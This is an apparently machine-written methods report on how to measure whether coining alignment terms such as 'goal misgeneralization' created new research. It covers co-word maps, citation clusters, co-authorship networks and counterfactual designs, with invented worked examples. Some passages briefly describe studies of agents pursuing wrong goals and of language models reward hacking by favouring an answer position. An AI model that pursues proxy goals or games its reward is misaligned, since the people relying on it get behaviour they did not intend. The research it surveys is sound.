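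Sociologists of science in Paris developed co-word analysis in the early 1980s. Callon, Courtial and colleagues (1983), in *From translations to problematic networks*, wanted an alternative to the usual division of influences on science into internal and external ones. Rip and Courtial (1984), in *Co-Word Maps of Biotechnology*, reason that authors who want to change a field have to use words it already accepts, so the familiar words around a new term are evidence of where its authors wanted it to belong. The method also works on reports and committee papers that cite little or nothing, so it is suitable for forum posts.

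### From documents to a map

A co-word study has six steps:

1. Extract the terms from each title and abstract, or use the keywords that authors or indexers assigned.
2. Merge variants, such as singulars and plurals, abbreviations and spellings.
3. Count the papers that contain each term and the papers that contain each pair of terms.
4. Normalise the pair counts, because common terms often occur together by chance.
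5. Cluster the terms, so that those with strong links to one another form a group.
6. Draw the terms as points and the strong links as lines.

Suppose that term A appears in 40 of 1,000 papers, term B in 100, and both in 20. If the terms were unrelated, about a tenth of the papers with A would also contain B:

expected papers with both = 40 × 100 ÷ 1,000 = 4

The terms occur together in 20 papers, so the ratio of actual to expected is 5. Rip and Courtial call this ratio the proximity index. They also describe two other measures:

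inclusion index = papers with both ÷ papers with the rarer term = 20 ÷ 40 = 0.50

Jaccard index = papers with both ÷ papers with either = 20 ÷ 120 = 0.17

In most of their maps, which cover ten years of a biotechnology journal, they drew a line only if the Jaccard index was at least 0.19. A and B would have no line between them, although they occur together five times as often as expected. The choice of measure matters even more for a new term:

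| Invented pair, in 1,000 papers | Papers with each | Papers with both | Ratio to expected | Jaccard | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms A and B | 40 and 100 | 20 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| A coinage and an older topic | 10 and 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Two very common words | 600 and 500 | 300 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Two very rare terms | 2 and 2 | 1 | 250 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Every paper with the coinage also mentions the older topic, but the Jaccard index is low because 90 other papers on that topic don't use the coinage. A map with a cut-off of 0.19 would leave out this link and include the one between the two common words, which is no stronger than chance. The ratio handles both cases correctly but gives a score of 250 to a pair of terms that share a single paper. For a coinage, the best approach is to use the ratio and require a minimum number of shared papers, such as five.

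The ratio also depends on the size of the corpus. If terms A and B had the same counts in a corpus of only 200 papers, the expected number would be 20 and the ratio would fall to 1. Rip and Courtial warn that expected values have no clear meaning when researchers build the corpus by searching for a keyword, and recommend the inclusion index in that case.

Two terms can also be linked entirely through a third. Suppose a new term appears in 20 of the 1,000 papers, all 20 of which mention reinforcement learning and five of which also mention robotics. If robotics appears in 60 papers overall, the expected number of papers with both the new term and robotics is 1.2, and the ratio of observed to expected is about 4. But if 50 of the 200 papers that mention reinforcement learning also mention robotics, we would expect five of any 20 of them to do so, which means the new term has no special connection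 with robotics.

### What a map can show about a coinage

A new term's strongest links show which older topics it has become connected to. Comparing maps from two periods shows whether those links changed. Rip and Courtial compared maps from 1970–74 and 1975–79, and in the later map glucose production had gained a link to cellulose as a raw material. Maps from successive periods could help date the drift in the meaning of mesa-optimization.

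Maps from different years can be compared only if they are built with the same rules and from similar numbers of papers. *Knowledge Discovery Through Co-Word Analysis* (He, 1999) describes maps of research on fish farming in which the average number of links per word rose from 2.33 in 1979 to 2.95 in 1981, and suggests that the field may have begun to integrate. The average could also have risen because indexers assigned more keywords to each paper.

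A map can also show whether a coinage links groups of terms that otherwise have little connection. The coinage may have brought two subjects together, or it may mean something different in each. To tell these apart, researchers can count the papers that contain the coinage and terms from both groups. If there are hardly any, the coinage probably has two meanings.

The map can't show the direction of influence. A link between "goal misgeneralization" and "distributional shift" looks the same whether the newer term drew people to the older topic or people already working on that topic adopted the new term. A link also doesn't distinguish papers that build on a concept from papers that criticise it. Distances on the page can mislead too. Rip and Courtial compare their maps to underground railway maps, where the lines show connections but not how far apart the stations are.

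### Two maps of AI safety

The review *AI Safety for Everyone* maps terms from 383 papers. The reviewers searched titles, abstracts and author keywords in Web of Science and Scopus in November 2023. A paper had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with a stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". The search found 2,666 papers, and the reviewers found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. They then excluded papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motivation or applied only to a narrow domain.

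Their map includes terms that appeared in at least ten papers and passed a test of relevance. It has four clusters:

- the motives for safety research, including trust, accountability and effects on health and society
- safe reinforcement learning, mostly the control of agents under constraints
- supervised learning, especially classifiers that tolerate noise and outliers
- adversarial attacks and defences

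The reviewers' description of these clusters doesn't mention mesa-optimization, goal misgeneralization or eliciting latent knowledge, the three terms tracked in this report. The map may still contain one of them, because the published figure omits some labels for lack of space. Elsewhere the review mentions mesa-optimization once, defining it as "an optimizer creating another optimizer" and citing Hubinger and colleagues. It never mentions the other two terms.

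The reviewers argue that the four clusters are a strong reason to see AI safety as an extension of ordinary engineering safety, but their search terms partly determined this result. A search for "robust" was bound to find work on noisy data, and noise and outliers were the largest category of risk in the review. A paper on goal misgeneralization that used none of the three safety words in its title, abstract or keywords could enter the review only through the citation search. The reviewers acknowledge that they left out most preprints and all forum posts. Kirchner and colleagues, who included the Alignment Forum, found a cluster on the foundations of alignment. The four clusters are therefore good evidence that journals and conferences publish a lot of engineering work on safety, but weak evidence of its share of all safety research.

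The map depends on the search terms. In *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) searched Scopus for the phrases "AI safety" and "safe AI" and analysed 608 documents from 1995 to June 2025. They mapped keywords that occurred at least five times. One group covered ethics and governance, another covered adversarial attacks, robustness and cybersecurity, and a third linked existential risk with superintelligence and value alignment. They report no cluster on noise-tolerant classifiers. People who write about existential risk often call their subject "AI safety", but engineers who write about noisy data may never use the phrase.

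None of the three coined terms is among the 20 most frequent keywords in Azmi and colleagues' study. The last keyword on that list appears in 25 documents, so a coined term could appear in fewer and still be on the map.

The list also depends heavily on how variants of a term are merged. Azmi and colleagues say that they standardised synonyms, but "reinforcement learning" (66 documents) and "reinforcement learnings" (38) remain separate, as do "machine learning" and "machine-learning". "Article", a document type, appears as a topic. One of the 20 most cited documents in the study is a review of battery management for aircraft. A few off-topic documents hardly affect a keyword found in 200 others, but they could create or hide links for a new term found in only six.

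### Testing the settings

The two maps also use different minimum counts, so a newly coined term in seven papers could appear on Azmi and colleagues' map but not on the one in *AI Safety for Everyone*. Researchers should draw the map with several minimum counts and check whether the term's main links remain.

The cut-off for drawing a line needs the same test, and a link that appears at only one setting is not worth reporting. With the cut-off at a Jaccard index of 0.19, 22 of the 49 keywords in Rip and Courtial's map for 1970–74 disappeared. Rip and Courtial suggest lowering the cut-off in steps and note that the overall pattern often stays much the same over a range of values.

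Cluster boundaries can be just as arbitrary. In one method that He describes, the program starts a cluster from the strongest link, adds terms in order of strength until the cluster has ten words, and then starts a new cluster. A newly coined term that would have been the eleventh word may end up in another group, which makes it look like part of a separate subject.

To test whether a grouping is stable, researchers can cluster the terms 100 times, each time leaving out a random tenth of the papers and varying the maximum size or number of clusters. Suppose that "goal misgeneralization" falls into the same cluster as "safe exploration" in 92 runs and the same cluster as "adversarial examples" in 41. The first grouping is stable enough to report, but the second depends on the settings.

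Specialists should also review the map. In a 1986 comparison, some experts reportedly doubted the reliability of the co-word results. A later version of the method added two measures that help with this review: density, the average strength of the links inside a cluster, and centrality, the strength of its links to other clusters. A cluster with low density may be an accident of the settings, so specialists should check it first.

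### Clusters built from citations

Researchers can also group papers by citations instead of words. Toner and Acharya (2022) did this in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, using a map of science from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The study is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how the two approaches differ.

Toner and Acharya started from clusters of papers linked by citations and selected the 42 in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5 per cent contained a keyword for robustness, interpretability, reward learning or AI safety in general. They read a selection of titles from each and kept 13 clusters. They then read a random sample of papers from those 13 and dropped any cluster in which less than 40 per cent of the papers seemed relevant. The remaining eight contained 15,197 papers.

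Because a cluster needed only a few papers with the right words, this method could find related work that used other vocabulary. That would help trace research on eliciting latent knowledge, since papers on "secret knowledge" may cite the same sources as papers that use the original name. Grouping by citations could also separate different uses of a word. The references in *MesaNet*, for example, would probably place it among papers on sequence models.

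Citation clusters can also miss relevant work. Toner and Acharya note that some work on reward learning may have fallen into clusters on general reinforcement learning, which they did not count. Writing about AI risk formed a separate cluster of 1,268 papers, which they described in an appendix because most of it wasn't technical. A theoretical paper on mesa-optimization could easily have ended up in that cluster.

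Judging relevance was also difficult. For one cluster on reward learning, the main text gives the estimated share of relevant papers as 81 per cent, while the appendix gives 56 per cent. Both figures are above the 40 per cent cutoff, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the choice of clusters, but it would affect any estimate of the amount of relevant work.

Citation maps also change as new papers cite old ones. CSET updated its map before the study came out, and the eight clusters no longer existed in their original form. Toner and Acharya could only list the most similar new ones. Anyone using such a map should save the list of papers in each cluster, since its number may later refer to different papers or to none.

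### Co-authorship between safety and ethics

A map of co-authors can show whether a new term has spread beyond the group where it began. Roytburg and Miller mapped the co-authors of 6,442 conference papers on AI safety and AI ethics. They labelled a paper "pure" safety or ethics if it matched keywords from only one subject, and "mixed" if it matched both. They then scored authors the same way across all their papers, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Among the remaining 4,564 authors, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within safety or within ethics.

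This percentage needs a baseline, just as a count of shared papers does. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of collaborations involving a safety author stayed within safety, and 68.2 per cent of those involving an ethics author stayed within ethics. Together, the three figures imply that about 47 per cent of all collaborations were within safety, 36 per cent within ethics and 17 per cent between the two. If the same authors had chosen partners at random, about 51 per cent of collaborations would have been within one group.

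The gap between 83 and 51 per cent is large, but the labelling method inflates it, because a joint paper counts towards every author's label and so makes those labels more alike. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors, which doesn't correct for this. A fairer test would label each co-author in a pair using only the papers written without the other.

They also say that the collaborations within each group are between people who work exclusively on one subject. That can't be true of the whole network. People who write only pure safety papers can't share a paper with people who write only pure ethics papers, so the 17 per cent must involve authors with mixed records. Such authors made up 51 per cent of the 4,564, and the calculation seems to have assigned them to one side or the other.

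Other results suggest a milder division. Five or fewer steps through the co-authorship network connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety authors and 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics authors. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors accounted for 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the groups. Most of this concentration came from the shape of the network rather than the division between subjects, since the figure was still 52.9 per cent when the authors' subject labels were shuffled.

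To apply the method to a new term, researchers would mark the authors who use it and count the separate parts of the network they belong to. Twenty papers from one group of collaborators are weaker evidence of uptake than 20 from people who have never worked together. However, co-authorship doesn't show who has read whose work. An ethics researcher may have learned a term from a safety paper without knowing anyone who wrote the paper.

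### Reach and consistent usage

Cheng and colleagues tested whether such patterns predict how far a new term will spread. For each of their nearly 60,000 terms, they measured every year how closely the authors using it were connected:

social embeddedness = pairs of authors who had collaborated in the past ten years ÷ all possible pairs

Low embeddedness means that the people using a term mostly haven't worked together. A one-standard-deviation increase in embeddedness went with 15 per cent fewer articles using the term the following year. Cheng and colleagues conclude that ideas spread further when they reach unrelated communities. The advantage was about one extra article a year during a term's first seven years, and more than 15 a year after two decades. Most terms coined in alignment research are still in that early period.

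Consistent usage had a stronger association. Cheng and colleagues measured consistency by comparing how often a term appeared with each of its neighbouring terms in one year and the next. A one-standard-deviation increase in consistency was associated with 53 per cent more articles. They argue that a new idea is easier to understand and adopt once authors consistently connect it with the same established ideas.

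Their measure of consistency can miss a drift in meaning, because it ignores neighbours that are new in the second year. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of counts have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. Suppose that a term's neighbours change as follows:

| Neighbouring term (invented counts) | Papers in year 1 | Papers in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inner alignment | 8 | 4 |
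| Deceptive alignment | 6 | 3 |
| Gradient descent | 0 | 12 |

With only the two original neighbours, the similarity is

(8 × 4 + 6 × 3) ÷ (√(8² + 6²) × √(4² + 3²)) = 50 ÷ (10 × 5) = 1

Including gradient descent raises the second square root from 5 to 13, which lowers the similarity to 50 ÷ 130, or 0.38. A study of a coined term should include its new neighbours, because they may be the first sign that the term's meaning has changed.

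Both associations may also partly reflect how common a term already is. Suppose authors always work in separate teams of four. If 20 authors use a term, 30 of the 190 possible pairs have collaborated, so embeddedness is 0.16. If 200 authors use it, embeddedness is 300 out of 19,900, or 0.015, even though people collaborate in the same way. Consistency has the opposite bias, because a term's neighbours will be more stable if it appears in 200 papers a year than if it appears in two.

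Common terms also tend to stay common, and Cheng and colleagues' controls don't include the number of articles using the term in the current year. The results held when they predicted usage two and three years ahead, but a term can stay popular for that long. The comparison terms for a new alignment term should therefore match it in both number of authors and number of papers.

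## Testing whether the name created new work

A term can reach many unconnected groups and keep its meaning without leading to any research that people would not have done anyway. To find out whether naming a concept created work, researchers have to estimate the counterfactual, which is the research that would exist if nobody had named it:

effect of naming = work done − work that would have been done without the name

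Researchers can count the work that was done, but they can't observe the work that would have been done without the name. They also need to decide what "without the name" means. If Langosco and colleagues had kept the term "objective robustness failure", the same experiments would exist under a clumsier name, so comparing against that case measures only the value of a better name. Comparing against the same experiments with no name measures the value of naming. Comparing against a world without the experiments measures the value of the whole paper, which is probably what a funder wants to know.

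### Other explanations for a rising count

A steep rise in the number of papers on a newly named concept may reflect relabelling, where authors apply the new name to work they would have done anyway. Shah and colleagues provide clear examples in an appendix that reinterprets older results as goal misgeneralization. In one, a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow. In another, a skin cancer classifier was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Others had published both results by 2018. If relabelling explains a rise, papers using older names should become rarer as the new name spreads.

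The field may also have grown. Safety papers at the three conferences counted earlier rose more than fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025, so the number of papers on a concept would have risen just as much even if its share of safety papers had stayed the same.

A third possibility is a common cause, such as a new model or tool. Most of the experiments by Langosco and colleagues adapt Procgen, a set of video games released in 2019 for testing how well agents generalise. Procgen made these experiments and later ones easier, so it might explain both. If so, research on unnamed problems studied with the same games should have grown at the same time.

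Finally, several people may have had the same idea independently. Koch and Langosco report in a paper with colleagues that they each independently proposed demonstrating goal misgeneralization, so someone else might soon have done the experiment too.

### The Wikipedia experiment

The best way to rule out most of these explanations is to choose at random which ideas get the treatment. General growth, common causes and independent discovery then affect the treated and untreated ideas alike. Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, did this with Wikipedia articles. They listed topics from graduate chemistry courses at leading universities and paid PhD students $100 per article to write about those that Wikipedia lacked. This produced 43 articles, including one on the synthesis of the compound hydrastine. They uploaded a random half in January 2015 and held back the rest.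 To keep the halves comparable, they randomised within groups of articles that had the same author, branch of chemistry and type of topic.

They then compared the wording of all 43 articles with papers in 50 leading chemistry journals, from the six months before the upload and from a six-month period that began three months after it. They measured cosine similarity, giving more weight to rarer words.

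In Thompson and Hanley's early version of the study, journal papers became 0.09 percentage points less similar to the held-back articles because the vocabulary of chemistry was changing. Relative to that decline, similarity to the uploaded articles rose by 0.12 points, which Thompson and Hanley interpret as a change in about one in 830 meaningful words in the journal papers. The held-back articles were essential as a control group, because a before-and-after comparison of the uploaded articles alone would have shown only about a quarter of the estimated effect.

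A later revision by Thompson and Hanley gives an effect of 0.033 points, measured against a much lower average similarity of 1.48 per cent. It estimates that each Wikipedia article influenced about 250 papers to some extent. This is a rough figure, scaled up from 41 papers at one publisher, Elsevier, on the assumption that papers from other publishers responded the same way.

Citations could not have shown this effect. Only about 0.01 per cent of scientific papers cite Wikipedia. Experts may not want to admit using an encyclopedia, universities discourage students from citing it, and authors may feel that its facts are too well known to need a source. Even if authors had cited everything they read, the citations would not have shown what they would have written without Wikipedia.

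The experiment is good evidence that an accessible explanation can change how researchers write, but weaker evidence about the effect of new names. The chemistry topics were already named and taught in university courses, so Thompson and Hanley tested the effect of explaining an established topic where people would see it. The pages also averaged over 4,400 views a month. A second set of 45 articles, on econometrics, drew only about 100 views a month and showed no clear average effect, so a new name introduced in a little-read post may have no clear effect either.

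This experiment, too, measured wording, so it can't separate new research from relabelling. In the later version, the effect was largest in the introductions of journal papers and about half as large in their methods sections. That pattern would fit authors describing the same experiments in different words. But the estimate for methods sections is only 1.3 times its standard error, so it doesn't establish either an effect or its absence. Thompson and Hanley also point out that chemists may plan their methods more than nine months before publication, in which case any effect on methods would fall outside the study period. They could not extend that period because other people kept editing the Wikipedia pages.

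Researchers could test the effect of naming more directly by choosing 40 unnamed research problems, publishing an explanation of each, and naming a random half of them. All 40 explanations would have to be equally easy to find. The results would take years, and most of the problems might attract too few papers to show a difference.

### Comparing named and unnamed ideas

Researchers cannot randomise names that already exist, but they can match each named idea with unnamed ideas that had similar numbers of papers and authors when it was named. This assumes that the matched ideas would have attracted equal amounts of work if none had been named. The assumption is doubtful because people tend to name ideas they expect to matter.

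Unnamed ideas are also hard to find. The concepts closest to goal misgeneralization, such as "shortcut learning" and "underspecification", have their own names. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* notes that even the distinction central to the concept had another name in 2018, when Christiano contrasted "malign" generalization failures with "benign" ones.

A before-and-after comparison with a control group, also called difference-in-differences, allows for lasting differences between the ideas. Thompson and Hanley used the same calculation:

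extra papers = (named idea after − before) − (unnamed ideas after − before)

Suppose that papers on a named idea rise from 10 to 50 a year, while papers on a group of matched unnamed ideas rise from 10 to 30. The estimate is 40 − 20 = 20 extra papers. If the four counts vary independently by chance, the 95 per cent range runs from about 0 to 40, so even a difference this large is barely distinguishable from zero.

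The method assumes that, without the name, papers on the named idea would have grown in parallel with papers on the unnamed ideas. When the two groups start from different levels, researchers must decide whether "parallel" means adding the same number of papers or growing by the same percentage. If the named idea had risen from 10 papers to 50 and the unnamed ideas from 20 to 60, the named idea would have no extra papers by the first rule and 20 by the second.

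Relabelling complicates the result further. Suppose someone reads the 50 papers and concludes that 15 are relabelled. Some might be studies of spurious correlations in images, for example. If the 15 were counted only because they used the name, they should be removed, leaving 35 papers and an estimate of 5. But the control group already accounts for 20 papers of growth that would have happened anyway. If the 15 relabelled papers are part of that growth, removing them subtracts the same work twice, and the estimate should stay at 20. To decide, researchers have to determine whether a search by subject would have found each relabelled paper without the name.

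| Invented example | Calculation | Extra papers |
|---|---|---|
| Original counts | (50 − 10) − (30 − 10) | 20 |
| All 15 relabelled papers entered the count only because of the name | (35 − 10) − (30 − 10) | 5 |
| Only 9 of the 15 did | (41 − 10) − (30 − 10) | 11 |
| The search missed 8 early papers on the named idea | (50 − 18) − (30 − 10) | 12 |
| The name drew 5 papers away from the unnamed ideas | (50 − 10) − (35 − 10) | 15 |

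These errors can add up. With 15 papers to remove and 8 early ones missed, the estimate would be −3. If the name drew five papers away from the unnamed ideas, research as a whole would also gain only 10 papers, because five of the 15 extra papers would replace work on something else. Alignment has few researchers, so a popular concept could easily draw them away from related concepts.

### Building a better comparison

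When no single idea makes a good match, researchers can use synthetic control, which combines several comparison topics and weights them so that the mixture tracks the named idea's paper counts from before it was named. Suppose an idea had 6, 8 and 10 papers in the three years before someone named it, while topic A had 4, 8 and 12 and topic B had 12, 8 and 4. A mixture of three quarters A and one quarter B gives exactly 6, 8 and 10. If A later reaches 36 papers and B reaches 12, the mixture reaches 30, which is the estimate of how many papers the idea would have had without its name.

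The method assumes that a mixture that fitted before the naming would have kept fitting without the name. This is more believable after 15 years of similar movement than after three, because a few small counts can match by luck. Goal misgeneralization has almost no history to match, since Langosco and colleagues knew of no earlier academic work that focused on it. Large language models have also affected some topics far more than others, so even a mixture that fitted well before the naming could stop fitting for reasons unrelated to the name.

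All these designs need a count of papers on the idea from before the name existed. A search for the name would not find these papers, but text similarity can help. Researchers take the founding paper's description of the idea, delete the name, rank older papers by how closely their wording matches the description, and read the closest matches.

This assumes that wording identifies the idea equally well in every period. Thompson and Hanley's held-back articles suggest otherwise, because the wording of journal papers drifted away from that of the articles within a year. A search based on a 2022 description will therefore miss some older papers that described the same idea in different words. After the naming, authors are also likely to borrow phrases from the founding paper, which makes their work easier to find. Both effects make growth look larger than it was. Searching with descriptions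 from several periods should reduce them. One such description could be the 2019 passage by Hubinger and colleagues about an agent trained on red doors. Most searches built on the language of agents and rewards would miss the paper on wolves and huskies.

### Fixed effects

Some ideas attract more work because they are better, and matching on numbers of papers can't fully correct for that. Cheng and Weinberg (2021) faced this problem in *Marginalized and Overlooked?*, which studied whether biomedical researchers neglect women's ideas. They tracked words and short phrases that first appeared in article titles and abstracts between 1980 and 2008. Over five years, researchers took up ideas from mostly male teams 25 per cent more often than ideas from mostly female teams, but the ideas might have differed in quality.

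Cheng and Weinberg got around this by using the fact that most teams had several authors. For each idea, they took researchers who had worked on related subjects and found which of the idea's originators was nearest to each of them in the network of co-authors. They could then test whether researchers nearest to a woman were less likely to use the same idea than researchers at the same distance from a man. They gave each idea its own baseline, called a fixed effect, which removes anything about the idea, including its quality, that affects all its potential users equally. They also gave each researcher a baseline, since some people take up new ideas more readily than others. At short distances, a gap remained between the ideas of women and men.

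A study of naming could use the same approach to follow many ideas over many years:

papers on an idea in a given year = the idea's baseline + the year's baseline + the effect of naming, if the idea has a name by then + chance

Each idea's baseline removes lasting differences in quality between ideas, and each year's baseline removes growth that all the ideas share. Applied to the two groups and two dates in the earlier example, the formula again gives 20 extra papers.

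Fixed effects can't remove a change that happens to one idea just as someone names it. A name usually comes with a paper, and often with experiments and code, so the formula's estimate of the name's effect would include their effects too. Cheng and Weinberg avoided much of this difficulty by comparing different people's use of one idea. A similar study of naming would need some researchers to learn the name long before others did, for reasons unrelated to their interest in the idea.

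Their method of choosing ideas would also bias a study of naming. They kept only the 0.01 per cent of each year's new terms that later received the most mentions, or between 63 and 188 terms a year. That worked for comparing users of the same idea, but a study of only successful names would leave out the names nobody adopted and make naming look far more effective than it is.

### What existed before "goal misgeneralization"

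Much of the relevant research came before the name. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues published work on underspecification, the problem that training data often leave several solutions equally good. They retrained models, changing only the random starting point, and found that the models did equally well on ordinary tests but behaved differently on unfamiliar data. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that two of their environments are underspecified in this sense. Research on shortcut learning, where a model relies on a feature that only happens to predict the right answer, is also older than the name.

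This literature mostly lacked a distinction between a system that loses its abilities in a new situation and one that uses them for the wrong goal. But that distinction is older than the name too. Langosco and colleagues credit Hubinger and colleagues and a separate 2019 work by Mikulik with perhaps the first explicit versions of it.

Even some of the founding experiments began under other names. The test with keys and chests came from a 2019 Alignment Forum post about "mesa misalignment". The maze in which the cheese always sits in one corner came from a 2020 post about "inner alignment". Shah and colleagues' main example, the agent that follows a partner around coloured spheres, came from a project on how agents learn from one another. Shah and colleagues gave the behaviour a new interpretation, but the researchers on that project had already suggested training the agent with a wider range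 of partners so that it would stop following bad ones.

The name can't have caused any of this work. Its effect, if it had one, has to appear in later papers.

### Eleven later papers

Eleven papers from 2023 to 2026 that discuss goal misgeneralization show how hard it is to tell whether the name caused new work. Six report new experiments, methods or theory about it.

The most detailed study is *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023). Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, apparently because it had learned to look for colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze that cut training time per agent from about 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics processor, which let them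 train over 1,000 agents. They found that an agent could detect the line through either the red or the green colour channel of the image, and that its choice of channel was arbitrary. Agents that relied on green often preferred a green line to the yellow gem, which looked like a preference for shape. Retraining an agent from a different random starting point could reverse its preference.

This was new research by people outside the founding group, but it might have happened without the name. Ramanauskas and Şimşek connect their result to D'Amour and colleagues' work on underspecification, so they could have presented it as part of that literature. They needed Langosco and colleagues' experiment, though, and began by running its code. The web address of that code still contains "objective robustness failures", so the old name evidently didn't stop them from using it.

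*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* depends more on the concept. The training methods it tests date from 2020 to 2022, and their developers promoted them as ways to make agents learn faster and stay competent in new situations. Research on these methods would probably have continued without the concept. But the paper's count of hoarded keys, described earlier, makes sense only to someone looking for agents that pursue the wrong goal.

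The other four also start from the founding experiments or the questions they raised. Nait El Barj and Sautory used GPT-4's preferences to correct an agent in the maze. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) uses the coin game to test whether an agent does better if it can ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) formalises the problem as part of an approach in which the agent learns several possible rewards. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places trained agents in new environments with two objects and tries to predict from their training which object they will choose. Langosco and colleagues ended their paper by asking which proxy goals agents are most likely to learn, so this 2026 study looks like work that their paper encouraged.

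*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) is on the border between new work and relabelling. It describes language models trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models learned to favour that position, which the paper presents as goal misgeneralization. The experiments are new, but the title and measurements are about reward hacking, so the researchers might well have run the experiments without the concept of goal misgeneralization.

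The remaining four mention goal misgeneralization only in passing. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites both founding papers to support one step in an argument about human override of AI systems. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) defines the term in its related work section. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the experiments as background to a governance proposal. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* discusses how its methods relate to the concept but says that the work did not start from it.

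These papers were hand-picked, so the split of six, one and four is not an estimate for the whole literature. They also all use some form of the name, so we can't tell from them what people would have studied without it. Still, the founding experiments probably created new work, because several later papers reuse their environments to answer questions that make little sense without them. There is much less evidence that the name itself created new work. It may have made the work easier to find and group together, since five of the six papers with new research have it in their titles.

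### Whether the change of name is a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, an outside event changes one thing and leaves the rest unchanged. Thompson and Hanley describe one from a 1978 strike at the *New York Times*. During the strike, the paper's journalists kept writing about studies from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but readers never saw the articles. Phillips and colleagues could therefore separate the effect of publicity from the journalists' skill at choosing important research. They found that coverage in the newspaper increased a study's citations in the first year by 72.8 per cent.

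One paper called the same idea first "objective robustness failure" and then "goal misgeneralization," but much else changed at about the same time. ICML published the paper in 2022, which gave it more authority and probably more readers. After the first preprint, Krueger joined the paper, proposed a formal definition and another experiment, and did much of the writing. In October 2022, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind released a second paper with new examples and a broader definition. ChatGPT came out the following month. If we simply compared 2021 with 2023, we would count the effects of all these events as effects of the new name.

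A control group could remove some of these confounding effects. Researchers could compare the paper with others that ICML accepted in 2022 after a year on arXiv and that kept their original terms. This would account for the usual benefit of conference publication and some of the growth after ChatGPT, but not for the effect of DeepMind's paper, which combined the name with the new examples. Even a perfect comparison would show only that one name worked better than another.

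The name change alone therefore can't serve as a natural experiment, but it could be one case in a larger study of preprints whose authors replaced a central term between versions. With several hundred such papers, accidents like a famous second paper would matter less. The comparison could still be confounded, because authors may choose better names when they expect a paper to do well or when reviewers have already helped them improve it.

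### Asking the authors

Interviews can supply information that counts cannot, because only the researchers know what else they were considering. An author may remember, for example, that a project was nearly finished before anyone suggested the term. Written accounts can be just as useful. Langosco and colleagues' statement of who did what shows that Koch and Langosco made their proposals independently and that Krueger joined later. The disclaimer in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* settles a question that its citation to Langosco and colleagues leaves open.

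The main objection is that memory and courtesy bias such accounts. Someone who has used a term for four years may struggle to remember thinking about the problem without it, and may date its influence too early. Researchers may also overstate their debt to colleagues, possible reviewers or their interviewer, or understate it because they like to be seen as original. Courtesy is probably a bigger problem in alignment than in chemistry, because alignment is a small field in which many people know one another. Even an honest author can only guess what they would have done without the term.

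Interviewers can reduce these biases by asking how a project began before they mention the concept. They should also ask for documents from the time, such as grant applications, early drafts and dated code. If a proposal written before the name was coined describes the same experiment, the name did not create that experiment, even if the researcher now remembers otherwise. It helps if the interviewer has no connection with the founding authors and can promise anonymity.

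In interviews, authors who use the name can explain how it affected their own work, but they are also the most likely to value it. Interviewers should also talk to researchers on matched ideas that have no name, and to people who worked on underspecification before 2022, some of whom may have dropped plans for similar experiments when the founding papers appeared. The founding papers would have replaced that work, so each dropped project would lower the estimate of how much they added.
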